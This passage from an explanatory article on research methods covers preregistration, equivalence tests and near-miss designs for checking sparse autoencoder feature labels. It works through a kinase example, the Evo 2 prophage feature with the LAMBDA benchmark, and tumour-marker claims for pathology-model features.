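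5. Deposit the plan somewhere public with a date.

Researchers often omit the inconclusive zone, which leaves them to argue afterwards about a result that just misses the threshold. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, shows how to report a result in that zone. One of its preregistered tests required an accuracy gain of 8.25 percentage points. The gain was 6.4 points, and the study lists the outcome as "UNCLEAR". It lists another preregistered test as unscorable because a sanity check failed, which is right when the instrument doesn't work.

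To see how the zones and the sample size fit together, suppose a biologist swaps the catalytic-loop histidine for a tyrosine in a set of kinases. She counts the kinases on which the feature fires before the swap but not after it. She wants to use the label to choose which residues to mutate in the laboratory, and can tolerate one wrong choice in four, so the smallest share that matters is p₀ = 0.75. If the histidine reading is right, she expects a share of p₁ = 0.90. The number of kinases she needs is roughly

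n = ([1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀))² = ((0.712 + 0.384) / 0.15)² ≈ 54

The 1.645 limits the chance of a pass to 5% if the true share is 0.75, and the 1.28 makes a pass 90% likely if the true share is 0.90. She rounds up to 60 kinases. A result of 51 or more of the 60 is a pass, because the 90% confidence interval for the share then lies entirely above 0.75. A result of 39 or fewer is a fail, because the interval then lies entirely below 0.75. A result from 40 to 50 is inconclusive.

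A registration date is weaker evidence in this field than in medicine, where a clinical trial can't produce results before patients enrol. A biologist can run a feature on a whole database, look at the outcome and then register a "prediction". She can rule this out by testing proteins that curators add to the database after the registration date, or by having a colleague choose the test proteins later. An independent registry such as the Open Science Framework is also better evidence of the date than her own code repository, where she can set the date on a saved version herself.

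### Equivalence tests

Some readings predict that nothing will change. If a feature fires on the catalytic-loop histidine, for example, its activation shouldn't depend on how tightly the kinase binds ATP. A non-significant result doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when there is an effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure for supporting such a prediction. The researcher first sets an upper and a lower bound from the smallest effect of interest, then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects at or above the upper bound and one to reject effects at or below the lower bound. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds, and she can treat the effect as too small to matter.

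Suppose the biologist measures activation (as a share of the feature's maximum) on kinase mutants whose ATP affinities span a 10,000-fold range. She sets the bounds at a slope of ±0.05 per tenfold increase in affinity. A slope at either bound would change activation by 0.2 over the whole range, twice the standard deviation of 0.1 that she expects among mutants with equal affinity. The four results below are invented.

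| Slope | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Verdict on "no dependence on affinity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | −0.013 to 0.033 | Not significant | Pass |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Significant | Pass |
| 0.04 | 0.050 | −0.042 to 0.122 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.077 to 0.123 | Significant | Fail |

The ordinary test is misleading in the middle two rows. A slope of 0.02 differs from zero but is too small to matter, and a slope of 0.04 with a large standard error could be zero or more than twice the bound. To get a standard error of 0.014, she needs about 25 mutants, five at each of five affinities.

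The bounds should come from something outside the test. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100 mm scale, where 9 mm is the smallest difference that matters because patients report feeling "slightly better" at that point. For a replication, *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* uses the "small telescopes" approach, which sets the bound at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Sometimes neither option is available. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports finding no clear basis for a bound and uses a conventional small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation. Because the paper gives its reason, readers can judge the choice for themselves.

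### Registered reports

Preregistration doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a study because its result is dull. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) explains that in a registered report, reviewers assess the introduction, methods and analysis plan before the research begins. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Afterwards, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan. The format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, according to *A qualitative analysis of stakeholder experiences with Registered Reports Funding Partnerships*, and by 2022 more than 300 journals offered it.

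Laboratory biologists have used Registered Reports too. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* describes a project in which the journal *eLife* reviewed and published each replication plan before the experiments started. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that a second round of review also makes departures from the plan easier to notice than in ordinary preregistration.

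Review can delay the start of a study by several months, according to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. That is a long delay for an SAE analysis that takes a day to run, but it is more reasonable for the laboratory work that follows, where a team might spend a year making and testing mutants because of a label.

### What SAE studies have fixed in advance

Kendiukhov's paper includes a scorecard of "success criteria defined for this study". The paper gives no date for these criteria and mentions no public registration, so a reader can't confirm that he set them before seeing the results. The last column of this table adds figures from elsewhere in the paper.

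| Criterion | Required | Reported result | Related figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features that match pathways | At least 20 | 141 | The count covers every group, across 18 layers |
| Ablation more than twice as strong on labelled genes | Most features | 60% | Median ratio 2.36 |
| Transcription factors with a specific response | At least 30% | 6.2% | 10.4% with the multi-tissue SAE |
| Unannotated features in clusters | At least 10% | 95–98.5% belong to larger groups | 2–3% form clusters |
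| Features tracked across layers | At least 50% | 97–99.8% have a strong link to a later layer | 2–3% match a feature in the next layer |

He reports the transcription-factor failure prominently, which counts in his favour. The successes deserve more caution. Two groups of features in each layer would have given 36, enough to satisfy the first criterion. For tracking across layers, a feature counts as a success if it fires together with at least one of about 4,600 features in a later layer more than eight times as often as expected by chance. This is another best-of-many comparison, and it doesn't show that the same feature persists. The criterion fails badly when features are matched by decoder direction, which is a more direct measure. For unannotated features, he rates the result "partial" and notes that he measured membership of larger groups instead of clusters. Stating the exact measure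 alongside each threshold would have prevented both substitutions.

Guo and colleagues call an analysis prespecified if they fixed the quantity to estimate and the decision rule before computing the outcome, and they list every analysis that doesn't qualify. They also report a prediction that failed. When they ablated several features together, they expected interactions between the features to account for more than half of the gradient's error in at least three of four models, but this happened in only one.

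One of the main results in their abstract, that gradients pick sets of features with larger ablation effects, comes from a post hoc analysis. They designed the analysis after seeing the overall results but before evaluating it, which is better than choosing the comparison after seeing its result. The body of the paper labels the analysis as post hoc, but the abstract doesn't distinguish it from the prespecified ones. They released the specifications with the code, so readers can check the rules but may not be able to confirm when the team wrote them.

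Jedryszek and Crook matched each description to a database category before computing any enrichment, so they could not search the categories afterwards for one that fitted. They first tested whether features that recur in retrained SAEs are easier to interpret, and found no difference. They disclose that they then moved to features that fire less often, partly because another analysis had shown a stronger effect there. In the new sample, 53% of the recurring features passed the odd-one-out test, compared with 12% of all features. Because the earlier analysis influenced the choice of sample, the size of that difference needs checking on new features.

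*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) is a rare example of a preregistered SAE study. The researchers predicted that planes defined by active features would have more holonomy, which measures how much a direction has rotated after being carried around a closed loop. Before looking at the measurements, they fixed the analysis, a minimum effect size and four possible verdicts. They found the opposite of what they predicted. With a flexible analysis, they could have made adjustments until the results matched the prediction, or presented the reversal as what they had expected.

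### Arbitrary thresholds and the freedom to explore

The purpose of fixing a threshold is to make it independent of the result. An arbitrary number can do that, even though, as critics point out, nothing in nature changes at 30% or at an F1 of 0.5. Researchers can also check whether a different threshold would change the conclusion. If the true rate of specific transcription factors were 30%, Kendiukhov would have found three or fewer out of 48 about six times in 100,000. Even at a true rate of 20%, the probability is below 1%, so his conclusion would be the same with a criterion of 20%. Jedryszek and Crook varied their cut-off for a recurring feature from 0.35 to 0.70, and the share that passed the odd-one-out test stayed between 35% and 64%, well above the 12% for all features. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, however, the threshold decides the verdict, because a gain of 6.4 points would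 have been a success with a threshold of 6. When a result depends on the threshold like this, there is good reason to call it inconclusive and report the estimate.

Exploration is a more serious concern, because nobody can preregister a discovery. Jedryszek and Crook found their HRD feature by looking through a sample of features, and they would have missed it under a plan that allowed only prespecified tests. But preregistration restricts only what a researcher can present as a test. She can search freely in one set of proteins if she tests the resulting reading on another. Registered reports also let researchers include unexpected findings, as long as they identify them as such.

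Fixing a plan in advance doesn't improve a poor measure, such as one that relies on an incomplete database. The best protection against a poor measure is to run the whole procedure on a few features with known answers before registering the plan.

### A prediction sheet for the kinase feature

All the numbers in this example sheet are invented. The sheet combines near-miss inputs, a dose-response series and an ablation, with every threshold fixed in advance.

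| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading | The feature fires on the catalytic-loop histidine of protein kinases and needs that histidine to fire |
| Strongest rival | The feature responds to ATP binding, more strongly when binding is tighter |
| Firing | Activation of at least 0.6 of the maximum in a separate calibration set |
| Unit | One protein, with no two kinases sharing more than 40% of their residues |
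| Control | The feature keeps firing in at least 55 of the 60 kinases after a similar swap at an unrelated position |
| Exclusions | Any mutant with more than twice the natural protein's reconstruction error; the next kinase on the list replaces it |
| Record | Plan, protein lists and code in a public registry before anyone runs the model on the test proteins |

The four tests use 90% confidence intervals. Any result between a pass and a fail is inconclusive.

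| Test | Reading predicts | Rival predicts | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss: in 60 kinases, swap the histidine for tyrosine and count those where firing stops | 54 | Close to 0 | 51 or more | 39 or fewer |
| Near-miss: count firings on 100 ATP-binding proteins with other folds | 2 | 80 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| Dose-response: slope of activation per tenfold increase in ATP affinity, in 25 mutants | 0 | 0.20 | Interval within ±0.05 | Interval entirely outside ±0.05 |
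| Zero-ablation: fall in log-probability at the hidden histidine, minus the average fall at hidden pocket residues, in the 60 kinases | 0.9 | 0 or less | Interval above 0.5 | Interval below 0.5 |

If the ablation difference has a standard deviation of 1 across kinases, an average above about 0.71 passes and one below about 0.29 fails. The sheet also includes a prediction that the feature won't fire at the position where protein kinase A naturally has a tyrosine. Firing there would suggest that the feature stopped firing on the mutants because they are unnatural, not because they lack the histidine.

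The biologist accepts the reading only if all four tests pass. If the predicted values are right and the tests are independent, a true reading will pass all four about 80% of the time. Requiring every test to pass also avoids the multiplicity problem that would arise if she could choose the most favourable result. She rejects the reading if either near-miss test or the dose-response test fails. If only the ablation fails, she can still claim that the feature fires on the histidine, but not that the model uses the feature to predict it. After an inconclusive result, she can register a new sheet with more proteins, but she can't move the cut-off on this one.

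## A worked case: the prophage feature in Evo 2

Feature f/19746 of the DNA model Evo 2 is labeled "prophage", and an outside group has tested it as a prophage detector. A prophage is the DNA of a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) inserted into a bacterium's genome. The bacterium copies it along with its own genes, often for so long that mutations and deletions leave only a remnant.

The evidence for the label also involves CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. A CRISPR spacer is a short piece of DNA, often from a phage, that a bacterium has stored between copies of a short repeated sequence. The cell makes RNA copies of its spacers and uses them to recognise and cut matching DNA that enters later.

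### How the Evo 2 team chose the feature

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 26 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They released the manuscript in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper a year later, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

To find a prophage feature, the Evo 2 researchers picked 100 prokaryotic genomes at random and located phage regions in them with the program geNomad. They cut out sequences of 100,000 bases, each with a phage region in the middle and bacterial DNA on both sides, and ran a contrastive feature search. Feature f/19746 had the largest difference in average activation of any feature in the SAE.

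The team then compared f/19746's activation in phage regions and in bacterial stretches of the same length, again across 100 random genomes. The manuscript doesn't describe a separate set of genomes for this comparison. By contrast, for a feature that responds to frameshift mutations in human genes, the team searched on 100 sequences and calculated precision and recall on another 500. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), by an outside group, used the same SAE to look for other features. It selected and displayed them on one dataset and called the results only "descriptive candidate associations". The same caution applies to the size of the difference for f/19746, although a chance match across so many genomes is unlikely.

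The search also favours features that share geNomad's mistakes. If geNomad sometimes labels other kinds of mobile DNA as phage, a feature that also fires on that DNA will score better than one that fires only on phages.

### What makes it fire

In the genome of the laboratory *E. coli* strain K12 MG1655, f/19746 activates on prophages annotated in RefSeq, a separate database. One is CPZ-55, a "cryptic" prophage (a remnant that can no longer produce phages). For the genome-wide plot, Brixi and colleagues set an activation to zero if the feature was inactive on both neighbouring bases, so the plot looks cleaner than the raw activations.

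The feature also fires on the spacers in a CRISPR array and on the DNA just after the array's last repeat, where there is no spacer.

The team displayed the three places where the feature activated most strongly outside the annotated phage regions of the 100 genomes. These places contained genes often found in prophages, such as genes for integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome, and invertases, which flip a stretch of DNA. They could be prophages that geNomad missed, but other mobile DNA also carries integrase genes. Three top-ranked examples also don't show how often the feature marks a real prophage when it activates outside the annotated regions.

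### Scrambling the spacers and the repeats

The team then edited the *E. coli* array to find out why the feature fires on spacers.

| Spacers | Repeats | Feature's response on the spacers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Fires |
| Each one scrambled | Natural | Fires as before |
| Natural | All replaced by the same scrambled sequence | Silent on the first two, fires on the rest |
| Natural | Replaced by scrambled sequences that all differ | Silent |

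Brixi and colleagues concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA and hasn't simply memorised phage sequences. The edits are good evidence against memorisation in this array. If the feature depended on memorised phage sequences, it should have stopped firing on the scrambled spacers and kept firing on the natural ones, whatever the repeats looked like. But the team edited only one array and didn't scramble a prophage, so the feature could still depend on familiar sequences in prophages.

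The result with identical scrambled repeats likely arises because Evo 2 predicts each base from the ones before it. At the first spacer, an unfamiliar repeat has appeared only once, so nothing marks it as a repeat, but by the third spacer it has appeared three times. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, found that Evo 2 infers abstract patterns better when its input contains more examples. They didn't study f/19746, but their finding makes it plausible that the model can learn a new repeat from earlier copies in the same input.

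Another plausible explanation is that the feature fires on whatever follows a repeat. Both this and the phage explanation predict firing on scrambled spacers. If the model associates spacers with phages, it can identify a spacer from the repeats around it, whatever the spacer's sequence. If the feature responds to position, the spacer's sequence doesn't matter either. Suppose the probability of the observed result is 0.90 under the phage explanation and 0.95 under the positional one. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95, so the experiment barely changes the odds between them.

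The other edits do little to distinguish the two explanations. Both predict that the feature will be silent when no repeat recurs, and that it will start firing once a new repeat has occurred enough times. Both also predict firing after the last repeat, because the model reads from left to right and its activations there can't depend on whether a spacer follows. They also make the same prediction for replacing the spacers with pieces of ordinary *E. coli* genes, although that looks like a stricter test.

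### Four readings of the firings

Two other possible readings are that the feature fires on mobile DNA in general, or that it fires on DNA whose composition is unusual for the genome. The table shows which observations each reading can explain.

| Observation | Phage association | Any mobile DNA | Unusual composition | After a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on annotated prophages | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they differ from the host | No |
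| Fires on natural spacers | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Fires on scrambled spacers | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Fires after the last repeat | Yes | Yes | Not obviously | Yes |
| Silent on natural spacers when all repeats differ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fires on unannotated regions with integrases | Yes, if they are missed prophages | Yes | Possibly | No |

The mobile-DNA reading explains everything the phage reading does. Spacers can come from sources other than phages, and *Function and Application of the CRISPR-Cas System in the Plant Pathogen Erwinia* describes a search for their sources among phages, plasmids and other mobile elements such as transposons. The Evo 2 manuscript introduces f/19746 as an example of how the model represents "mobile genetic elements". *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, which helped train the SAE, puts prophages and CRISPR elements under "Viral derived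 sequences". Firing on a plasmid with no viral genes would be correct under the manuscript's broader description but an error under Goodfire's.

Composition is a poor explanation for the feature's firing on spacers. Replacing the repeats with different sequences stopped the firing on natural spacers, even though the spacers' composition hadn't changed. Continued firing on scrambled spacers doesn't rule composition out, because scrambling normally preserves base counts. For prophages, composition remains a serious alternative explanation, because phage DNA can differ from its host's in GC content, and some detection programs use that difference.

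The positional reading explains the CRISPR results but not the prophage results, so f/19746 would have to respond to two unrelated things. The phage reading is simpler, and one feature firing in both places is some evidence that the model represents them similarly. This evidence isn't decisive, because an SAE can merge different things into one feature.

These activations could also share a cause unrelated to phages. The feature might respond when DNA suddenly becomes hard to predict. A spacer, scrambled or not, is hard to predict after a familiar repeat, and so is the DNA after the last repeat. If all the repeats differ, nothing in the array is easy to predict, so there is no sudden change. Phage genes might be hard to predict too, because they are very diverse. A researcher could check this by comparing the feature's activation with Evo 2's log-probability for each base in ordinary bacterial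 genes, where the two should be unrelated if the phage reading is right.

### The LAMBDA benchmark

In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark released in March 2026, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species. The reference list contains 386 verified prophages from published datasets. This test is better than the original comparison because the reference locations don't come from geNomad.

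The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of a table of correct and incorrect calls:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative calls, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. MCC is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for random guessing, and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. The binding-site feature used earlier to explain precision has an MCC of 0.73. When a concept is rare, MCC is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity, so a detector whose precision and sensitivity are both 0.64 would have an MCC of about 0.64.

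Feature f/19746 had an average MCC of 0.636 across the genomes. A small neural network that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's internal vectors to separate phage from bacterial DNA scored 0.680, and geNomad scored 0.794. The single feature came close to the trained network, so it clearly carries information about prophages, but geNomad is the better choice for someone who only wants to find them.

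The average also hides large differences between genomes. In some, the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it had a noisy background or fired sparsely in places unrelated to prophages. "Fires on prophages" is therefore too strong a claim about bacteria in general.

### The smoothing between the feature and its score

An MCC needs a yes-or-no call for each stretch of DNA, and the raw activations don't provide one. Lindsey and colleagues converted a model's signal into predicted regions in five steps:

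1. Subtract the genome's average score from each window's score and divide by the standard deviation, which removes differences in background between genomes.
2. Smooth the scores in both directions along the genome, so that each window's score also reflects its neighbours.
3. Keep the windows above a threshold.
4. Merge windows separated by small gaps.
5. Discard regions that are too short.

Suppose five consecutive windows in a prophage have scores of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2, a stray window elsewhere has a score of 3, and every other window has 0. In a simple version of the smoothing, each pass along the genome gives a window half its own score plus half the previous window's smoothed score, and the final value is the average of the forward and backward passes. The prophage scores become about 1.2, 0.6, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and the stray score becomes 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the prophage becomes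 one region of five windows. The stray window still has the highest score, but the length filter removes it because it forms a region of only one window.

The processing greatly improved the classifier on Evo 2, raising its MCC from 0.439 to 0.680 and cutting its false-positive rate from 12.5% to 1.2%, while recall fell only from 75.8% to 74.2%. The score of 0.636 likewise measures f/19746 combined with this processing, not the feature's activation at individual bases. Lindsey and colleagues also searched for the best settings for each model. If they used the same 80 genomes for that search, the scores are somewhat inflated.

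Smoothing and filtering are reasonable for prophages, which are often tens of thousands of bases long. But they would probably remove most firings on CRISPR arrays, because a spacer has only about 32 bases. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about the positional reading.

### Why the feature is noisy in some genomes

Lindsey and colleagues suggest two explanations. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, since much of its training data came from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Or the model may spread its prophage information over several components, including f/19746.

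These explanations predict different results for the classifier, which can use the model's whole vector. If Evo 2 encodes too little information about some bacteria, the classifier should do badly on the same genomes as the feature. If the information is spread across the vector, the classifier should do well on many genomes where the feature is noisy. Comparing the classifier's and the feature's scores on each genome would help distinguish the two explanations.

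Brixi and colleagues trained the SAE on an intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter model, so its features may be less clean if someone runs the SAE on the final version.

The label could also be wrong. If f/19746 responds to composition, it should detect prophages well where their composition differs strongly from their host's and poorly where they have come to resemble the host. A researcher could test this by checking whether the feature's MCC in each genome rises with the difference in GC content between the prophages and the rest of the genome. Lindsey and colleagues ran a related control on their classifier by shuffling the bases in phage and bacterial sequences. Its MCC fell to 0.012 on sequences of 2,000 bases, so the classifier hardly relies on base counts. This doesn't rule out that f/19746 responds to composition, because the feature may depend on different information from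 the same vector.

### Predictions that would separate the readings

The SAE is public as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, so researchers can test the readings without training anything. This table gives four tests. In two of them, researchers rewrite genes with different codons, the three-base units that encode amino acids. Several codons can encode the same amino acid, so researchers can change a gene's composition without changing its protein.

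| Input | Phage association | Any mobile DNA | Unusual composition | After a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile DNA without phage genes | Silent | Fires | Fires only if its composition is unusual | Silent |
| Prophage genes rewritten to match the host's composition | Fires | Fires | Silent | No prediction |
| Ordinary bacterial genes rewritten to match a prophage's composition | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
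| Ordinary DNA between copies of a repeat 1,000 bases apart | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Lindsey and colleagues have already collected near-miss inputs for the first row. They reviewed the genes in 305 unannotated regions flagged by at least two of seventeen models, and judged 22 to be likely phages. Another 47 were genomic islands or integrative conjugative elements, kinds of mobile DNA that share some genes with prophages. The regions come from the models' pooled predictions, so they aren't discoveries made with f/19746, but a researcher can now run the feature on them.

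She could count the feature as firing on a region if its average activation there is higher than in 95% of same-length stretches of ordinary DNA from the same genome. By chance, it would fire on about two of the 47 non-phage regions, and the probability of its firing on six or more is about 3%. She could therefore predict five or fewer under the phage reading and at least 24 under the mobile-DNA reading, and treat anything in between as inconclusive. As a control, the feature should fire on at least 15 of the 22 likely phages. If it doesn't, a low count on the other regions may only mean that the feature works poorly in those genomes.

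For the repeat test, she could insert ten copies of a scrambled 30-base sequence into ordinary DNA from each of 50 genomes, spacing them widely so that the result doesn't look like a CRISPR array. The positional reading predicts that the feature will fire just after the later copies in at least 40 genomes, and the phage reading predicts this in five or fewer. She should first confirm that the same repeats, placed 32 bases apart, make the feature fire from about the third gap onwards, as they did in *E. coli*.

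If the feature does not fire in the widely spaced version, it might still be positional in a narrower sense, firing only between closely spaced repeats. Changing the input can hardly distinguish this from recognising a CRISPR array, so the researcher would have to look at the model's output. She could raise f/19746 over a stretch of ordinary bacterial DNA and compare how much the log-probability changes for a phage gene placed after it and for a bacterial gene placed there instead. The phage gene should gain more if the model uses the feature to represent phage DNA, but not if the feature only marks a position between repeats. A null result would be hard to interpret, because Goodfire reports that steering Evo 2 is considerably more complex than steering a language model.

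## What "tumor marker" can mean for a feature in tissue images

In a clinic, a tumor marker is usually a molecule, such as the prostate-specific antigen that doctors measure in blood. When researchers label a feature of a pathology model a "tumor marker", they usually mean only that the images that activate it most show cancer. Those images are tiles, small squares cut from a scan of a stained tissue section, but a clinical claim may concern the whole slide or the patient.

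### Six clinical claims

The US Food and Drug Administration and National Institutes of Health sort biomarkers into seven categories. A diagnostic biomarker detects a disease or identifies its subtype. A prognostic biomarker indicates the disease's likely course, and a predictive biomarker identifies patients who will benefit more or less from a particular treatment. Doctors measure a monitoring biomarker repeatedly to follow a disease. The other three categories cover the risk of developing a disease, the body's response to a treatment, and harm from a treatment.

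| Claim | Unit | Reference standard | Supporting statistic | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells are present | Tile | Pathologists' outlines | Sensitivity and specificity | Diagnostic |
| Tumour cells make up a certain share of the tissue | Slide | Cell counts | Average error in the share | None; monitoring if repeated |
| The tumour has a certain grade | Slide | Several pathologists' grades | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | Diagnostic or prognostic |
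| The tumour has a certain mutation | Patient | DNA sequencing | Sensitivity and specificity | Diagnostic |
| The patient will probably do well or badly | Patient | Years of follow-up | Ratio of death rates, adjusted for age, stage and grade | Prognostic |
| A treatment will help this patient more than others | Patient | Randomised trial | Difference in the treatment's effect between patients with and without the marker | Predictive |

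The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose 80% of patients with the marker survive five years if they take a drug and 60% if they don't. For other patients, the rates are 60% and 40%. The marker is prognostic because patients who have it do better by 20 points with or without the drug, but it isn't predictive because the drug adds 20 points in both groups. If every patient in a study received the drug, the researchers would see only the 80% and 60% survival rates, and might wrongly conclude that the drug works better in patients with the marker.

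A feature can satisfy the first claim perfectly and fail all the others. Suppose it fires equally strongly on every tile that contains tumour cells and on no other tile. In 200 patients with lung cancer, it fires somewhere on all 200 slides, so whether it fires can't separate patients by grade, mutation, survival or response. Counting the tiles where it fires doesn't give the tumour's share of the tissue either. Suppose it fires on 40% of the tiles in each of two slides, and tumour cells make up 10% of the cells in those tiles on one slide and 90% on the other. The tumour's shares are then about 4% and 36%.

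A signal about outcome can also come from tissue other than tumour cells. Khan (2026), in *Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images*, trained separate models on different tissues from 562 colorectal cancer cases. The AUROC for five-year survival was 0.622 from fat, 0.604 from connective tissue and 0.601 to 0.605 from tumour.

### Stain, scanner, hospital and lookalike tissue

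Most laboratories colour cell nuclei purple with haematoxylin and the rest of the tissue pink with eosin. Tumours often have large, crowded nuclei, so a feature for dark purple areas could be mistaken for a tumour feature. The mistake could show up on slides from a laboratory that stains more heavily, where healthy tissue can also look dark purple. Colour and sharpness also vary between scanners.

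Hospitals differ in stain, scanner and patients. Suppose hospital A contributes 80 tumour slides and 20 benign ones, and hospital B contributes 20 tumour slides and 80 benign ones. A feature that fires on every slide from A and none from B has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 for tumour, although it can't tell tumour from benign tissue within either hospital. Researchers should therefore report results for each hospital separately.

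A less obvious possibility is that the feature detects a tissue type. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained an SAE called PICASSO on more than 120 million tiles from 32 cancer types. They used it to examine a model that detects breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The most influential feature fires on sheets of large tumour cells. In tissue from four patients, its activation correlated at 0.49 with the activity of PIGR, a gene that helps transport antibodies across epithelium (the tissue that lines ducts and glands). But a healthy lymph node has almost no epithelium, so an epithelium detector would produce the same results there. It would also fire on healthy milk ducts, which the researchers could use as near-misses.

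Benign tissue can also look malignant. In sclerosing adenosis, a harmless breast condition, the glands are crowded and distorted. Long-term inflammation of the pancreas can leave glands scattered in scar tissue, a pattern that resembles cancer.

A near-miss set should include these lookalikes, along with the same tissue stained or scanned elsewhere. In a tumour-fraction series, a pathologist picks tiles from one slide that range from entirely normal epithelium to entirely tumour, so the amount of tumour varies while the stain, scanner, hospital and patient stay the same.

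| The feature responds to… | Benign lookalikes | Same tissue, other stain or scanner | Tiles from 0% to 100% tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tumour cells | Silent | No change | Jumps at a low share, then stays level |
| The share of tumour cells | Silent | No change | Rises steadily |
| High grade | Silent | No change | Rises only in high-grade tumours |
| Epithelium | Fires | No change | Stays level |
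| Inflammation | Fires if inflamed | No change | Follows immune cells |
| Stain or scanner | Same as other tissue from that laboratory | Changes | Stays level |

The researcher should look at tiles before averaging over the slide, because an average mixes up the tumour's extent with its grade.

### Removing scanner and artefact features

*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to reduce scanner effects when predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years. The researchers had 8,141 pairs of images, each pair showing the same tissue under two acquisition settings. They trained a classifier to tell the settings apart using 3,840 features, then zeroed the features that most strongly indicated the second setting before training a relapse predictor.

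Masking 256 features gave an average AUROC of 0.696 on the two settings used in training, compared with 0.684 for the original model without an SAE. On four unseen variations in preparation and scanning, the original model scored 0.614, masking 256 features gave 0.610, and masking 3,500 gave 0.622. That 0.008 gain is small compared with the drop of about 0.07 caused by the new conditions, and it will look somewhat larger than it is because it comes from the best of 13 masking levels. The images came from one internal collection, so the study doesn't test transfer to another hospital. It tests the outcome claim for a combination of features, not for any single feature.

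Kim and colleagues found a larger effect in an artificial setup. They trained a tumour classifier on images in which folded tissue was usually normal, then tested it on images in which folds appeared with tumours. Its sensitivity fell from 0.990 to 0.612. Setting five features associated with folds to zero raised it to 0.950. This is good evidence that those features encode the artefact, although sensitivity alone doesn't show whether false alarms also increased.

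### Tests of presence and grade

An early study, *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), reported features that each correspond to a single biological concept. In *Histoscope*, two pathologists checked this kind of claim without seeing the tool's ratings, and judged that 82% of the sets of colorectal images they saw showed a single concept. This evidence supports naming a feature, but it doesn't support any particular clinical claim.

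Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested presence against gene activity measured on the same tissue, in 27 sections from 13 organs. For each of 52 cell types, nine of them cancerous, they looked for a group of SAE features whose activation follows the cell type's marker genes. They subtracted a penalty if the group also followed neighbouring cell types. For example, if a group correlates at 0.8 with carcinoma cells, and those correlate at 0.5 with nearby immune cells, we would expect the group to correlate at about 0.4 with the immune cells. A correlation of 0.6 would suggest that the group responds to the immune cells directly.

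The 52 cell types matched only 34 to 43 different groups without the penalty, depending on the model, and 46 to 51 with it. Many apparent matches had therefore been to groups that tracked a whole neighbourhood of cells. For ovarian carcinoma, the best group in the model Virchow2 had a correlation of 0.81, but models trained on ordinary photographs also tracked this cancer well, so detecting tumour cells may not require much knowledge of pathology.

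*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) is the most thorough test of grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3 (separate, well-formed glands) to pattern 5 (cords, solid groups or dead tissue). The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides, then trained it further on 812 small tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined the gland shapes. In all, 69 features received names, and unlike most labels, these names were part of the training.

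The AUROC ranged from 0.949 for cords to 0.719 for comedonecrosis, a form of dead tissue inside tumour glands, on samples from groups of pathologists left out of that training. The features for cribriform glands, which look like a sieve, scored 0.849 on biopsies from another hospital. They scored 0.789 (95% interval 0.629 to 0.963) on pattern 4 images alone, where the negatives most resemble cribriform glands. The transfer is encouraging, but the interval is too wide to establish how well the features separate cribriform glands from similar ones.

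A separate network used all 2,048 features to assign grades. Removing the named features for each pattern eliminated 98% of the network's calls for pattern 3, 49% for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5. For each pattern, removing any of 20 random sets of features eliminated at most 15% of the calls. The random features fired about as often as the named ones, but not necessarily in tumours, and a feature that fires in connective tissue would have little effect on tumour grades. A stricter control would use random features that are as active in tumour tissue as the named ones.

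The network's agreement with one pathologist (kappa) was 0.80 and 0.81 on two scanners but 0.66 on a third, for nearly the same biopsies. The study supports the presence and grade claims for the named features, with reservations about differences between scanners. Other researchers have linked cribriform glands to worse outcomes, but Zafeiriou and colleagues didn't test whether their cribriform features predict patient outcomes.

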